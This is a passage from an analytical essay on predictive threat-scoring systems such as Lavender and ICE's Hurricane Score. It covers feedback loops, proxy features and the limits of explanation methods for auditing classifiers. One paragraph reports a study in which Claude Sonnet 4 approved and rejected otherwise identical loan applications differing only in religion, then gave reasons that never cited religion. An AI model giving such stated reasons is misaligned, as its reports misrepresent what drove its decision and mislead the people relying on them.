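Yee mentions Lavender, software he says the Israeli military uses to identify alleged Hamas operatives for intelligence work and air strikes. The main account of its labels is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine that relies on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. One source, who had worked with the team that trained it, objected that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.

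If that is right, the model could also give high ratings to people outside the training set who share the rescue workers' habits. Rescue workers travel towards bombed buildings and take calls at all hours, and a model trained on their records as examples of militants could learn to associate those habits with militancy.

The officers also told Abraham that a manual check of several hundred names had put the system's accuracy at about 90 per cent. This figure depends on the label too. If the checkers counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, each one the system flagged would have raised its measured accuracy.

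In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military disputed the account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. A week later The Guardian published *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (Davies and McKernan, 2024), about a talk in which an intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from the known ones. The talk is hard to reconcile with the broad denial, but it does not establish what Lavender's training data contained. The only evidence on that point is the anonymous testimony, and nobody has published the data that could confirm or refute it.

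### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score, used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had a more concrete label, but it estimated flight risk rather than the risk of an attack. The two risks can differ, since a harmless person may disappear for fear of deportation and someone planning violence may keep every appointment.

The model scored immigrants in a programme that lets them live in the community under supervision, for example through a phone app or a GPS tracker. Nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in late 2024, according to *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024). DHS's inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, describes a model trained on inactive cases to find patterns associated with absconding. Officers could consider its score when deciding whether to tighten or relax a person's supervision.

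Absconding is a better label than most because a person's disappearance is an event, not an opinion. But official descriptions of the label differ. The inventory refers to people who "abscond". Hysen (2024), then the department's chief AI officer, refers in *AI at DHS* to people who fail to comply with the programme. In a letter that Parvini and colleagues obtained, he refers to people who fail to check in. A woman whose phone breaks on the day of a check-in, for example, has failed to check in but has not absconded. None of these descriptions specifies which events in the old cases counted.

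Hysen lists three of the inputs: the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. The most serious criticism concerns another input. Mackler (2026) writes in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that the model also used the level of monitoring a person had already received. Closer supervision therefore made a high score more likely, and that score could then justify even closer supervision.

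Mackler, an immigration lawyer, draws on government records released through litigation by three advocacy groups. *Reining in AI Surveillance*, by Just Futures Law, one of the three, describes a suit for such records filed in October 2024. Neither Hysen nor the inventory lists monitoring level as an input, although the inventory's phrase "case management details" is broad enough to include it. The claim therefore depends on a single article. A feedback loop is plausible even if monitoring level was not an input, because the department confirms that violations counted, and people under closer supervision have more rules to break and more devices recording their violations.

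### A feedback loop in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Ana and Rosa behave identically, and each misses 2 per cent of her required contacts for innocent reasons, such as a flat battery. Ana must make 10 contacts a year by telephone. Rosa's first officer happened to be cautious and assigned her an app that requires 100. Everyone's score starts at 1. It rises by one point for each step of supervision above the telephone and by one point for every two violations on record, up to 5. Officers move anyone who scores 3 or more up a step, and the step above the app is an ankle monitor with 350 contacts a year.

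| | Ana | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision in year 1 | Telephone | App |
| Expected violations by the end of year 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Score | 1 | 3 |
| Supervision in year 2 | Telephone | Ankle monitor |
| Expected violations by the end of year 2 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Score | 1 | 5 |

After two years Rosa has the highest possible score and Ana the lowest, and the only difference between them was one officer's caution. Removing the level of supervision from the formula would only delay Rosa's ankle monitor by a year, since she would score 2 after the first year and 3 after the second. Dividing violations by required contacts would work better, since the result is 2 per cent for both women.

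Comparing scores with outcomes could reveal that Rosa's score is too high if the label is disappearance, because the two women are equally likely to disappear. If the label is a missed check-in, the scores will look excellent, because Rosa will record about seven violations in the coming year and Ana will probably record none.

Retraining can also build this kind of loop into the model's weights. If ICE retrained the model on cases that closed after it introduced the score, the new training data would have included people whose supervision the old scores had influenced. This could lower scores as well as raise them. Supervision is meant to prevent people from absconding, and if it works, closely supervised people will abscond less often and a retrained model may rate them as safer.

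The department mainly replies to critics that the score did not make decisions. Hysen writes that officers treated it as one of many inputs. An officer who looked at Rosa's file might well notice that her violations were all caused by flat batteries. Mackler responds that review helps only if it is more than a formality. No published figure shows how often a score changed someone's supervision, so we can't tell how strong the loop was. Rosa could have done little about her score. According to Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, the department would not notify the people it scored or their lawyers, and the department's own entry rules out an appeal. Hendrix (2026) reported in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that the January 2026 inventory still included the score. ICE has since retired it.

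Officers' own decisions can also create a feedback loop. ICE has another tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain or release people after an arrest. The department does not consider it AI. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain its algorithm and concluded that it followed political preferences instead of risk. *The Human Factor* compared how often officers dissented from the tool's low-risk and high-risk classifications. When the difference between the two rates was larger, later versions of the scoring rules were more punitive. The rules changed in response to officers' disagreement, whether or not the people they wanted to detain were dangerous.

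### Why deleting a protected attribute does not remove it

Hysen's review found that ICE had not sufficiently tested the Hurricane Score for bias, more than five years after the agency began using it. His team and ICE then compared scores with recorded absconding and reported that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. This is useful evidence, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. If it is right about 900 of 1,000 people in each group, the 100 errors could all be false alarms in one group and all missed absconders in the other. The comparison also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct.

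Developers often try to prevent such bias by deleting the sensitive attribute. This fails when the label already reflects that attribute. In another invented example, an agency trains a model on 100,000 travellers, of whom 10,000 belong to a religious minority. The minority is no more dangerous than anyone else, but analysts have put 1 per cent of its members on a watchlist, compared with 0.2 per cent of other travellers. The developer deletes religion from the data but keeps a record of who orders a special meal. Sixty per cent of the minority order it, compared with 2 per cent of other travellers.

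If analysts ignored meals when they drew up the list, it would include about 64 of the 7,800 people who order the meal, or 0.82 per cent, and about 216 of the 92,200 who do not, or 0.23 per cent. A model with no data on religion would therefore use the meal as a sign of danger and score those who order it about 3.5 times as high as those who do not. More than three-quarters of the people who order the meal belong to the minority.

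The meal became useful to the model because the developer deleted religion from the data. Within each group, people who order the meal are on the list no more often than people who do not, so the meal would have added nothing if religion had stayed in the data. If the developer deletes the meal too, the model can use names, destinations or trips that coincide with a religious festival. Each may be a weaker proxy than the meal, but the model can combine them.

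The watchlist would look the same if members of the minority really were five times as dangerous. A developer who has only the list cannot tell these two situations apart, even by testing the classifier on held-out data labeled from it. The agency would need a record of what people did that does not depend on whom its analysts chose to investigate. If the analysts had listed both groups at the same rate, the meal would not have predicted who was on the list, and the developer could have left it in the data.

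## Why inspecting a model can miss a spurious feature

Suppose an agency gives an auditor its threat classifier, including every weight, and its training records. Few outsiders get this much access. She can score any record and trace every calculation. But a neural network may have millions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to something she could name, such as a special meal or a grey floor. Auditors therefore rely on explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output.

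### Three kinds of explanation

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one feature. The auditor shuffles that feature's values among the records and measures how far accuracy falls. Suppose the two-site clips came with a column for the site. The site rule classifies 95 per cent of them correctly. After shuffling, about 55 per cent of both the threats and the harmless clips are marked "site A", so the rule correctly classifies about 55 threats and 45 harmless clips, or half the total. The site's importance is therefore about 45 percentage points. The jacket cue has an importance of zero because the rule ignores it.

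A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between one person's score and a baseline score. To calculate it, a program adds the person's features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. For example, a model might give 10 points to an ordinary booking, which is the baseline, 20 if the ticket is one-way, 30 if the passenger paid in cash, and 80 if both are true. If the program adds the one-way ticket first, the ticket contributes 10 points and the cash 60. In the other order, the cash contributes 20 and the ticket 50. The averages are 30 for the ticket and 40 for the cash, which add up to the 70-point difference between the baseline and the score of a passenger with both features.

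A heat map colours each point of an image by its contribution to the output. One common method, which Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, works backwards through the network. It divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. Suppose two units contributed 8 and 2 to a score of 10. If three-quarters of the 8 came from the floor and one-quarter from the jacket, and all of the 2 came from the jacket, the floor receives 6 and the jacket 4.

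### Correlated features

Suppose a model adds 60 points to a passenger's score when a booking has at least two of three details: a certain route, a certain travel agent and payment in cash. It adds 25 points if the passenger bought the ticket the day before departure. In the agency's data, the route, the agent and the cash always occur together. If an auditor shuffles only the route, the agent and the cash are still either both present or both absent, so no score changes and the route appears to have no importance. The same happens if she shuffles only the agent or only the cash. Shapley values do credit the three details, but they split the 60 points into 20 for each, so the late purchase ranks first with 25.

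Shuffling the three columns together would reveal how much the model relies on them as a group, and the auditor can look for such groups by checking which columns rise and fall together. She still could not always rank the features within a group. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Underspecified training can produce equally good models that differ in which of two interchangeable features they rely on more. If retraining reverses the order, a ranking that reflects each model must change, and a fixed ranking will be wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the two features unranked.

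When two features are correlated, retraining a model can reverse their order in a Shapley-value ranking up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and they conclude that Shapley-value audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated. One audit might find that a model relies mainly on special meals, and the next audit, after routine retraining, might find that it relies mainly on destinations.

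They recommend averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained copies, which reduces reversals to below 1 per cent and shows interchangeable features as tied. This is good advice for an agency choosing which data to collect, but it is less useful to a passenger who wants to know why the model flagged him, because the average describes what training tends to produce rather than the particular copy that flagged him.

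### Features with no column

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on the travel agent by shuffling the values in that column of the booking table. The auditor can't do the same for posture, camera height or filming site in a video, because they have no columns to shuffle. A table can also lack a column for a feature the model uses. SKYNET's phone records had no column for "journalist", but a random forest could still respond to the combination of journeys and calls that a journalist's work produces.

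A heat map can help if the feature occupies its own part of the picture. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to photographs of faces, usually a bolder one if the person was smiling, and trained a model to recognise smiles. The heat maps highlighted the watermark in the corner, which made the problem easy to see. Features that cover the same area, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart with a heat map. If a map highlights the legs in a video, the model may be responding to the person's stride, shoes or limp, or to the camera angle.

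A single map can also look reassuring because the image happens not to contain the shortcut. An auditor who examined only footage from site B would never see the floor of site A highlighted.

### Importance is not evidence of a real link

At the airport where officers searched the north route ten times as often, an accurate explanation of the model would rank arrival route as the most important feature. It would not show that smugglers were equally common on both routes, because the error is in the labels the model was trained on.

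A high importance score can also make a harmless use of a feature look suspicious. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that adapts easily to customs. Suppose a parcel's weight on the scale equals its declared weight plus the weight of any contraband, and that parcels with a high declared weight contain contraband no more often than the rest. The best model subtracts the declared weight from the scale weight. Declared weight then counts for as much in the formula as scale weight, although it isn't associated with contraband. An auditor who saw it near the top of a list of important features might conclude that the office was targeting people for sending heavy parcels, when the model was only using it to subtract the weight of the legitimate contents.

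According to Haufe and colleagues, Shapley values, permutation importance and common heat maps all assign importance to features of this kind. Using a simpler model does not solve the problem. Even when the formula is a single subtraction, the reader has to know how the two weights are related to understand why it includes the declared weight. The same applies to a coefficient on nationality. The model may treat nationality as a sign of danger, or may use it to correct another feature that varies between countries for innocent reasons, and the coefficient alone does not show which.

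A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero for a passenger even when the model uses it. If a model adds 10 points for each trip abroad and the average passenger has made four, a passenger with exactly four trips gets a Shapley value of zero for travel, because his trips add the same 40 points as the average passenger's. A fifth trip would still raise his score by 10 points.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models such as neural networks, someone who has only the Shapley values for a case cannot, in general, do better than random guessing at whether a small change in a feature would affect the output. The proof concerns the worst case, but the researchers also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend changing the feature and querying the model again, many times. An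 auditor who has the model can do that easily, provided that the input data has a column for the feature.

### Plausible stories

Someone then has to judge the explanation. If the explanation is that a man scored high because he regularly travels between two cities and calls known militants, an officer can easily justify the score by reasoning that couriers do this, even though reporters do too.

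In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how easily irrelevant detail persuades people to trust a model. They showed 83 people the output of a model that predicted whether law candidates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent, below the 94.8 per cent it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

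All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics together with charts of each candidate's attributes and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was accurate, but none of it showed how the model worked. The group with the most information agreed with 82.6 per cent of the predictions, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other groups. They agreed with 89.3 per cent of the wrong predictions. No participant fully identified what drove the predictions.

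Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed this model at once, so their result shows the danger of selective explanations more than of honest ones. The participants were also members of the public, and a trained analyst might have asked what was missing. The risk for an agency is that its vendor decides what the analyst sees. Haufe and colleagues note that people can also manipulate explanation methods to produce misleading results.

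A language model can give plausible reasons for a decision without citing a feature that influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job interviews, loans and university places, and explain their reasoning. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It never cited religion. It described the debt as an insurmountable concern in the application it rejected, and the same level of debt as outweighed by creditworthiness in the one it approved. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. An agency that used a language model to recommend whom to question could not rule out such an effect by reading the model's stated reasons.

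### Chance findings

An auditor who tests 1,000 features at the usual 5 per cent level will find about 50 that appear to matter even if none does. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 per cent for each feature. She can still detect real effects at that threshold when she is testing what the model responds to, because she can score as many records as she likes.

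An auditor needs known cases to test whether a feature is linked to the threat. With only seven cases, a trait that 30 per cent of people share fails the corrected threshold even if all seven have it. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 4,600, which is more than four times the threshold. The auditor has to either accept coincidences or reject almost every feature, including any genuine cue.

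### Do explanations expose a shortcut nobody suspects?

Auditors often know which feature to look for, such as religion, but a filming site or a way of walking is harder to find because nobody may have thought of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one category, and trained classifiers on the results. They counted a model as flawed if making the same change to other images moved them into that category more than 85 per cent of the time.

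The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only predictions. Others saw heat maps, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or concept scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that someone has defined in advance. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median answers were:

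| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method led uninformed participants to reject a flawed model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median answer from 4 to 3, but an answer in the middle of the scale is unlikely to stop a deployment. The median fell below the middle only among informed participants who had concept scores, and those scores require someone to have thought of the concept. The blurred background was hard to detect even for researchers who knew about it. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it, so they could raise false alarms about sound models.

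*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more positive conclusion, that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It evaluated methods by comparing explanations of models with and without the shortcut. An auditor rarely has a version of the model without the shortcut, so she may miss a difference that researchers can measure.

Other methods sort the heat maps into clusters, so that the auditor can examine a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. If a model relies on the floor in some clips and the jacket in others, the two sets of maps should form separate clusters. Delzer and Bender tried this on five image collections. In four, they used only 1,000 images, with as few as ten in a category that contradicted the shortcut. The clusters were consistently accurate for only one collection, an artificial set of coloured squares whose shortcut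 was background brightness. Fully automatic clustering rarely worked, so the researchers usually drew the boundaries by hand, already knowing what to look for.

In tissue images from two hospitals, the method grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared on a few of them and missed the colour difference between the hospitals. In photographs of faces, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat the bar and the background as distractions. But the bar appeared in only one category, and background colour seems to have correlated with the label too. An auditor with no prior theory could therefore reasonably count both as discoveries, though she would still have missed the most important shortcut.

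*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a method that maps the contributions of the shortcut and the task separately, then groups the images. On five datasets, including faces, birds and chest X-rays, the groups could pick out small sets of images that contained a large share of the model's errors. The method would suit a weapon detector, because an officer can confirm its errors by opening the bag. It would help less with a classifier of intent, because nobody can say which of the travellers it cleared were planning something.

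### Programs that propose and test shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates guessing which spurious features a text classifier might use. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, after correcting for the number of tests. It then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's output changes.

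The final step matters because a model might not use every association in its training data. In a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of them and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern with a very strong association in the data had no confirmed effect on either model. In two collections of texts labelled positive or negative, the edits confirmed no reliance on any of the 13 patterns the researchers could test.

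UNMASK can find only what a short program can express, so it cannot find shortcuts such as topic or style. It can also miss simple shortcuts. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it recovered six of the eight identity groups that people had marked, but not "male" or "female". The edits are also limited, because removing a phrase may change something else in the sentence.

An agency could apply this method to a model that reads visa interviews or intelligence reports, if it had enough known cases. Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 examples for each task, balanced across the labels. With two labels, that would mean 2,500 threats. An agency with only seven known threats could replace the label with the classifier's own flags, because it can generate as many of those as it needs. It would then search for patterns that flagged texts share and use the edits to test whether the model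 relies on them. Neither step would show whether a pattern is related to the threat.

Arcuschin and colleagues have already run a search on language models that doesn't need known outcomes. Another language model reads 30 applications, proposes factors that might affect the decision, and writes pairs of applications that differ in one factor. The researchers then count how often the decision changes in each direction. They found effects of gender and race, which earlier studies had tested by hand, and of Spanish fluency and formal writing, which those studies had not covered. In the hiring task, the effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points, too small for a reviewer to notice by reading a handful of files.

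In sound recordings, a spurious feature has no column of its own in the data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained five classifiers on sounds that each had an accompanying sound: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech. All but the dog classifier did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound, so they had learned it as a shortcut.

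Their method only needs to query the model. It masks short stretches of a recording to find the moments that most affect the output, then has six audio models describe those moments. A language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and the method keeps those that at least three of the audio models support. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", although one of the audio models had recognised it. It reported no shortcuts in models that had not learned one.

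That last result covers only the companion sounds. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues could trace these to music cut short, real crowds in the background and an audio model's mistake, partly because their clips came with detailed labels for other sounds. An auditor of a police microphone system would have to investigate each such sound herself.

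The method could suit a gunshot detector, since an agency can record as many gunshots as it needs. A gait detector would need a similar program for video and a way to describe the feature in words. A slight difference between odd and even steps has no common name, as laughter does, and "man walking" would be no more useful than "continuous sound". Features of the filming site would also be difficult, because the audio method isolates a cue by masking some moments and keeping others. The grey floor at site A is visible in every frame, so removing frames would not separate it from the person walking across it.

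## When a predictive feature justifies a search

Suppose an audit finds that a classifier raises an airline passenger's threat score for ordering a certain special meal, and nobody at the agency can say why the meal should matter. The agency may reply that it does not need to know why, because the meal has predicted threats before. Doctors, after all, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

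Set out in full, the argument from prediction runs as follows:

1. In past data, people with the feature were more often threats than people without it.
2. The association will hold among the people whom officials screen from now on.
3. Acting on the feature will prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden on the harmless people it flags.
4. Officials may act on any feature that meets these three conditions.
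5. Therefore, officials may search people who have the feature without knowing why it works.

An explanation may be the best evidence that a premise is true, even though none of the premises refers to one. Much of the dispute is about whether other evidence can replace it.

### The case for prediction

Counterterrorism is mostly about preventing attacks, so it already requires prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, defends predictive models on this basis. Security checks, surveillance and travel restrictions use scarce resources and limit people's rights. A government that predicts better can impose them on fewer people.

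This argument gets stronger as surveillance takes less labor. Watching someone used to take officers' time, so a state could watch only a few people. Facial recognition and automated reading of messages remove that limit, and a state that cannot tell whom to watch may end up watching everybody. Automated analysis could also let agencies delete most records early, whereas many now keep everyone's records for years.

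McKendrick also argues that models could reduce human bias. An agency can count a model's errors, compare them across groups and try to reduce them, but an officer's hunch has no error rate. Crude profiles predict terrorism poorly. In British data, fewer than 3 in 10,000 male converts to Islam had been convicted of terrorism, and more than 90 per cent of convicted terrorists were not male converts. A model that combines many kinds of behaviour might do better. Before the Manchester bombing of 2017, an experimental algorithm had picked out the attacker as someone who merited a closer look, but it was sorting people whom the security service had already investigated, which is far easier than sorting every passenger.

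The paper attaches strict conditions. An agency must validate a model before using it, test it separately on different groups, check that each kind of data improves the predictions, and retire it if it predicts too poorly. The model should not adjust itself while in use. Software should do the first stage of analysis, so that nobody reads the records of people it does not flag. A person who understands the model's limits should then decide what happens next, treating a flag as a reason to look more closely and never as proof.

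None of these conditions requires anyone to know why a feature works, because validation is supposed to show that it does. But validation needs known cases, and a model that identifies all seven of seven known threats could still miss 35 per cent of threats overall. McKendrick accepts that sufficiently accurate prediction of terrorism may prove impossible, and under her conditions an agency would then have to abandon the model. Her argument is strong for customs searches, where officers find contraband every day, but much weaker for the rare attackers who are her main subject.

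One of her examples shows how easily a weak test can pass for validation. She imagines an airport model, based on travel patterns, payment methods and signs of unease, that halves the number of people searched. The airport could publish this figure to reassure travellers who suspect racial profiling, but the figure would not show that the model works, because cancelling every second search would also halve the number. The airport would have to show that officers still find as much as before. It would also have to show who is still being searched to answer the suspicion of profiling.

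### Whether the association is real and will last

An agency should at least be able to show that a feature predicted something in the past. In 2016 the Israeli company Faception claimed that its software could recognise terrorists, paedophiles and great poker players from their faces. It had already signed a contract with a homeland security agency, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Company Claims Its Software Can Look At Your Face*. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, reasoned that DNA determines personality, which shows in the face. Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studies how people perceive faces, called the evidence for such judgements "extremely weak". Faception did not disclose how its software worked.

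Faception's case is the opposite of the meal order, because the company had an explanation of why faces should reveal terrorists but, if Todorov is right, very little evidence that they do. Gilboa expected governments to weigh the software's findings alongside other sources, which is sensible for a weak signal. But if the score carries no information, combining it with good evidence can only make the resulting judgment less accurate.

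An association can also be real and still be a poor basis for action. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The association was real because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to the hospital sooner and were treated faster. A hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

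Acting on the meal order could also destroy its predictive value, because an attacker can easily order the standard meal instead. Even if the rule is secret, members of a group can take several ordinary flights and see which of them officers search. A bomber cannot avoid the weight of a bomb so easily. An agency can judge how hard a feature would be for an attacker to drop if it knows why the feature works, but not from past data alone.

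The best defense of using a predictive feature is that no association is guaranteed to last, and an agency can monitor its results and drop any feature that stops working. How quickly it can do this depends on how often it finds real cases. A customs office that opens parcels every day might notice the change within weeks. An agency looking for attackers might wait years for its next known case, and would meanwhile keep searching people who order a particular meal.

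Courts have sometimes asked for better evidence than a resemblance to past attackers. McKendrick describes a German programme to find terrorist "sleeper cells" by selecting people by fixed characteristics, such as religion, and checking them against other databases. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled the programme unconstitutional because it intruded on people who were not under suspicion when there was no specific threat. The authorities had chosen the characteristics from impressions of earlier attacks, which McKendrick considers too weak a basis.

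### Whether the benefit outweighs the burden

The programme described earlier screens 50 million passengers a year, 50 of whom are threats. Suppose that 10 per cent of the threats order the meal, compared with 2 per cent of harmless passengers. If officers search everyone who orders it, they will search about a million people, five of whom are threats, whereas a million random searches would include one threat.

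A defender can make the searches seem worthwhile even if only one in 200,000 of the people searched is a threat. If each search takes ten minutes, officers take up 33,000 hours of travellers' time, or just under four years, for every threat they search. An attack that killed 100 people would destroy thousands of years of life.

This calculation assumes that searching an attacker stops the attack. If only one threat in a hundred is carrying something on that flight that officers would recognise, the time spent per attack stopped rises to about 380 years. The calculation also compares the searches with doing nothing, although the officers could instead follow up tips or use a better cue. And if attackers learn to avoid the meal, the million searches will include none of them, which is worse than choosing passengers at random.

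Ten minutes also understates the burden. If most people who order the meal belong to one religious minority, the same families will be searched trip after trip while other passengers watch. Some of these families may become less willing to report a real threat. McKendrick notes that people who feel watched may also avoid sensitive political topics, although nobody can predict or measure this effect well. It seems wrong to ignore these harms because they are hard to measure, but a defender of the searches can fairly say the same about their deterrent effect.

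### Unreadable and senseless features

People who object to an unexplained flag may mean either that nobody can tell what the model did, or that they can tell but the rule makes no sense to them. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for a person to follow. They call it nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but cannot tell a sensible story about why they hold. In plainer words, such features are unreadable or senseless, where "senseless" means only that nobody has made sense of them yet. A feature can be either, both or neither:

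| | People can see why it would indicate a threat | Nobody can see why |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the rule | Flag tickets bought with a stolen card | Flag a certain meal |
| Nobody can read the rule | A network responds to a jacket weighed down by a weapon | A network responds to a pattern that has no name |

If a rule is unreadable, an agency can use an explanation method or a simpler model. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) consider after-the-fact explanations of very little value to policymakers and prefer models that people can read directly, though they warn that these may be less accurate. Neither remedy helps with the meal rule, which is already easy to read. The agency still lacks an account of how the association got into the data. It might find, for example, that analysts had put members of one religion on a watchlist more readily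 than they had other people.

A feature may be a good one even if no one can explain why it predicts the outcome. Selbst and Barocas imagine a hospital model that links pneumonia deaths to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors would have no ready explanation for this link, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason alone. Requiring a causal link would not ensure that the feature made intuitive sense, since the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as correlations.

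Someone therefore has to decide whether to keep or discard strange features by default. Selbst and Barocas find that computer scientists tend to keep them unless they are obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would discard them unless somebody can explain them, at least where they put a protected group at a disadvantage. The better default seems to depend on how many coincidences the data are likely to contain. If an agency searches 100,000 common traits for those shared by all seven known cases, about 22 will match by chance, so a trait it cannot explain is probably a coincidence. If a customs office has data on thousands of contraband parcels, a strong association is very unlikely to be due to chance. The office would still have to rule out confounds and biased labels, but it would have some reason to keep a feature it could not explain.

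A plausible explanation is little protection against a spurious feature, because one is easy to find. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. Either version had sounded convincing. An analyst could likewise say that attackers are devout if they order the meal more often, or that they are trying to blend in if they order it less often. A useful explanation has to predict something else that the agency can check, such as whether the association disappears among passengers of the same religion.

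### Whether outweighing the burden is enough

Someone searched because of a meal may feel wronged, even if the searches do more good than harm overall. They might complain that the decision was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman (2022) examine this complaint in hiring and lending in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, and conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision is usually not a wrong in itself. In their example, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is pursuing his own aims inefficiently, but he does not owe applicants efficiency. If he rejects people because of their race, he does wrong them, but because he discriminates, not because he is inefficient.

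This argument is harder to apply to officials. An employer may choose by any criteria the law allows, but an officer who searches someone uses public power and needs a public reason. Creel and Hellman themselves treat criminal justice separately, because the interests at stake create a duty to be accurate. An airport search is less serious than a conviction, but in this respect it seems closer to criminal justice than to a job application.

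Their other conclusion applies more strongly here. Arbitrary treatment becomes a moral problem, they argue, when one system applies the same arbitrary rule everywhere. Suppose 1,000 travellers each take 20 flights a year. If each officer independently stops 1 per cent of passengers on a whim, there will be about 200 stops, and few travellers will be stopped more than once. If all the officers use one classifier that always flags the same ten people, there will also be 200 stops, but those ten people will be stopped on every flight. They favour remedies that break up this uniformity, including some randomness in the decisions. Adding randomness to a threat classifier would cause it to miss some real threats if the feature is sound, but no additional ones if the feature is spurious.

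The other complaint is that a statistic about people who order a meal is not evidence about this passenger. Philosophers of law have argued over such evidence for decades. In an example by L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo and only 499 of them have paid. The organiser sues one spectator chosen at random. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent, which ought to meet the civil standard of more likely than not, yet making him pay seems plainly unfair. Judith Jarvis Thomson explained this by arguing that the evidence has no causal connection with anything he did, since the numbers would be the same if he had bought a ticket.

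Short steps under a heavy coat have such a connection with a load, since the person would probably have walked differently without the load. A devout passenger would have ordered the meal whether or not he was planning an attack, so the meal has no such connection with an attack. On Thomson's view, the meal would therefore not justify a search even if its association with attacks were perfectly stable.

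The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects the distinction. He points out that a court believes an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is also a statistic. He is right that all evidence relies on generalisations, but the distinction still reflects a difference in how evidence can be tested. A lawyer can ask the witness about the light and the distance, and the answers may show that this witness was wrong, whereas nothing a passenger says about his meal would change what the statistic implies.

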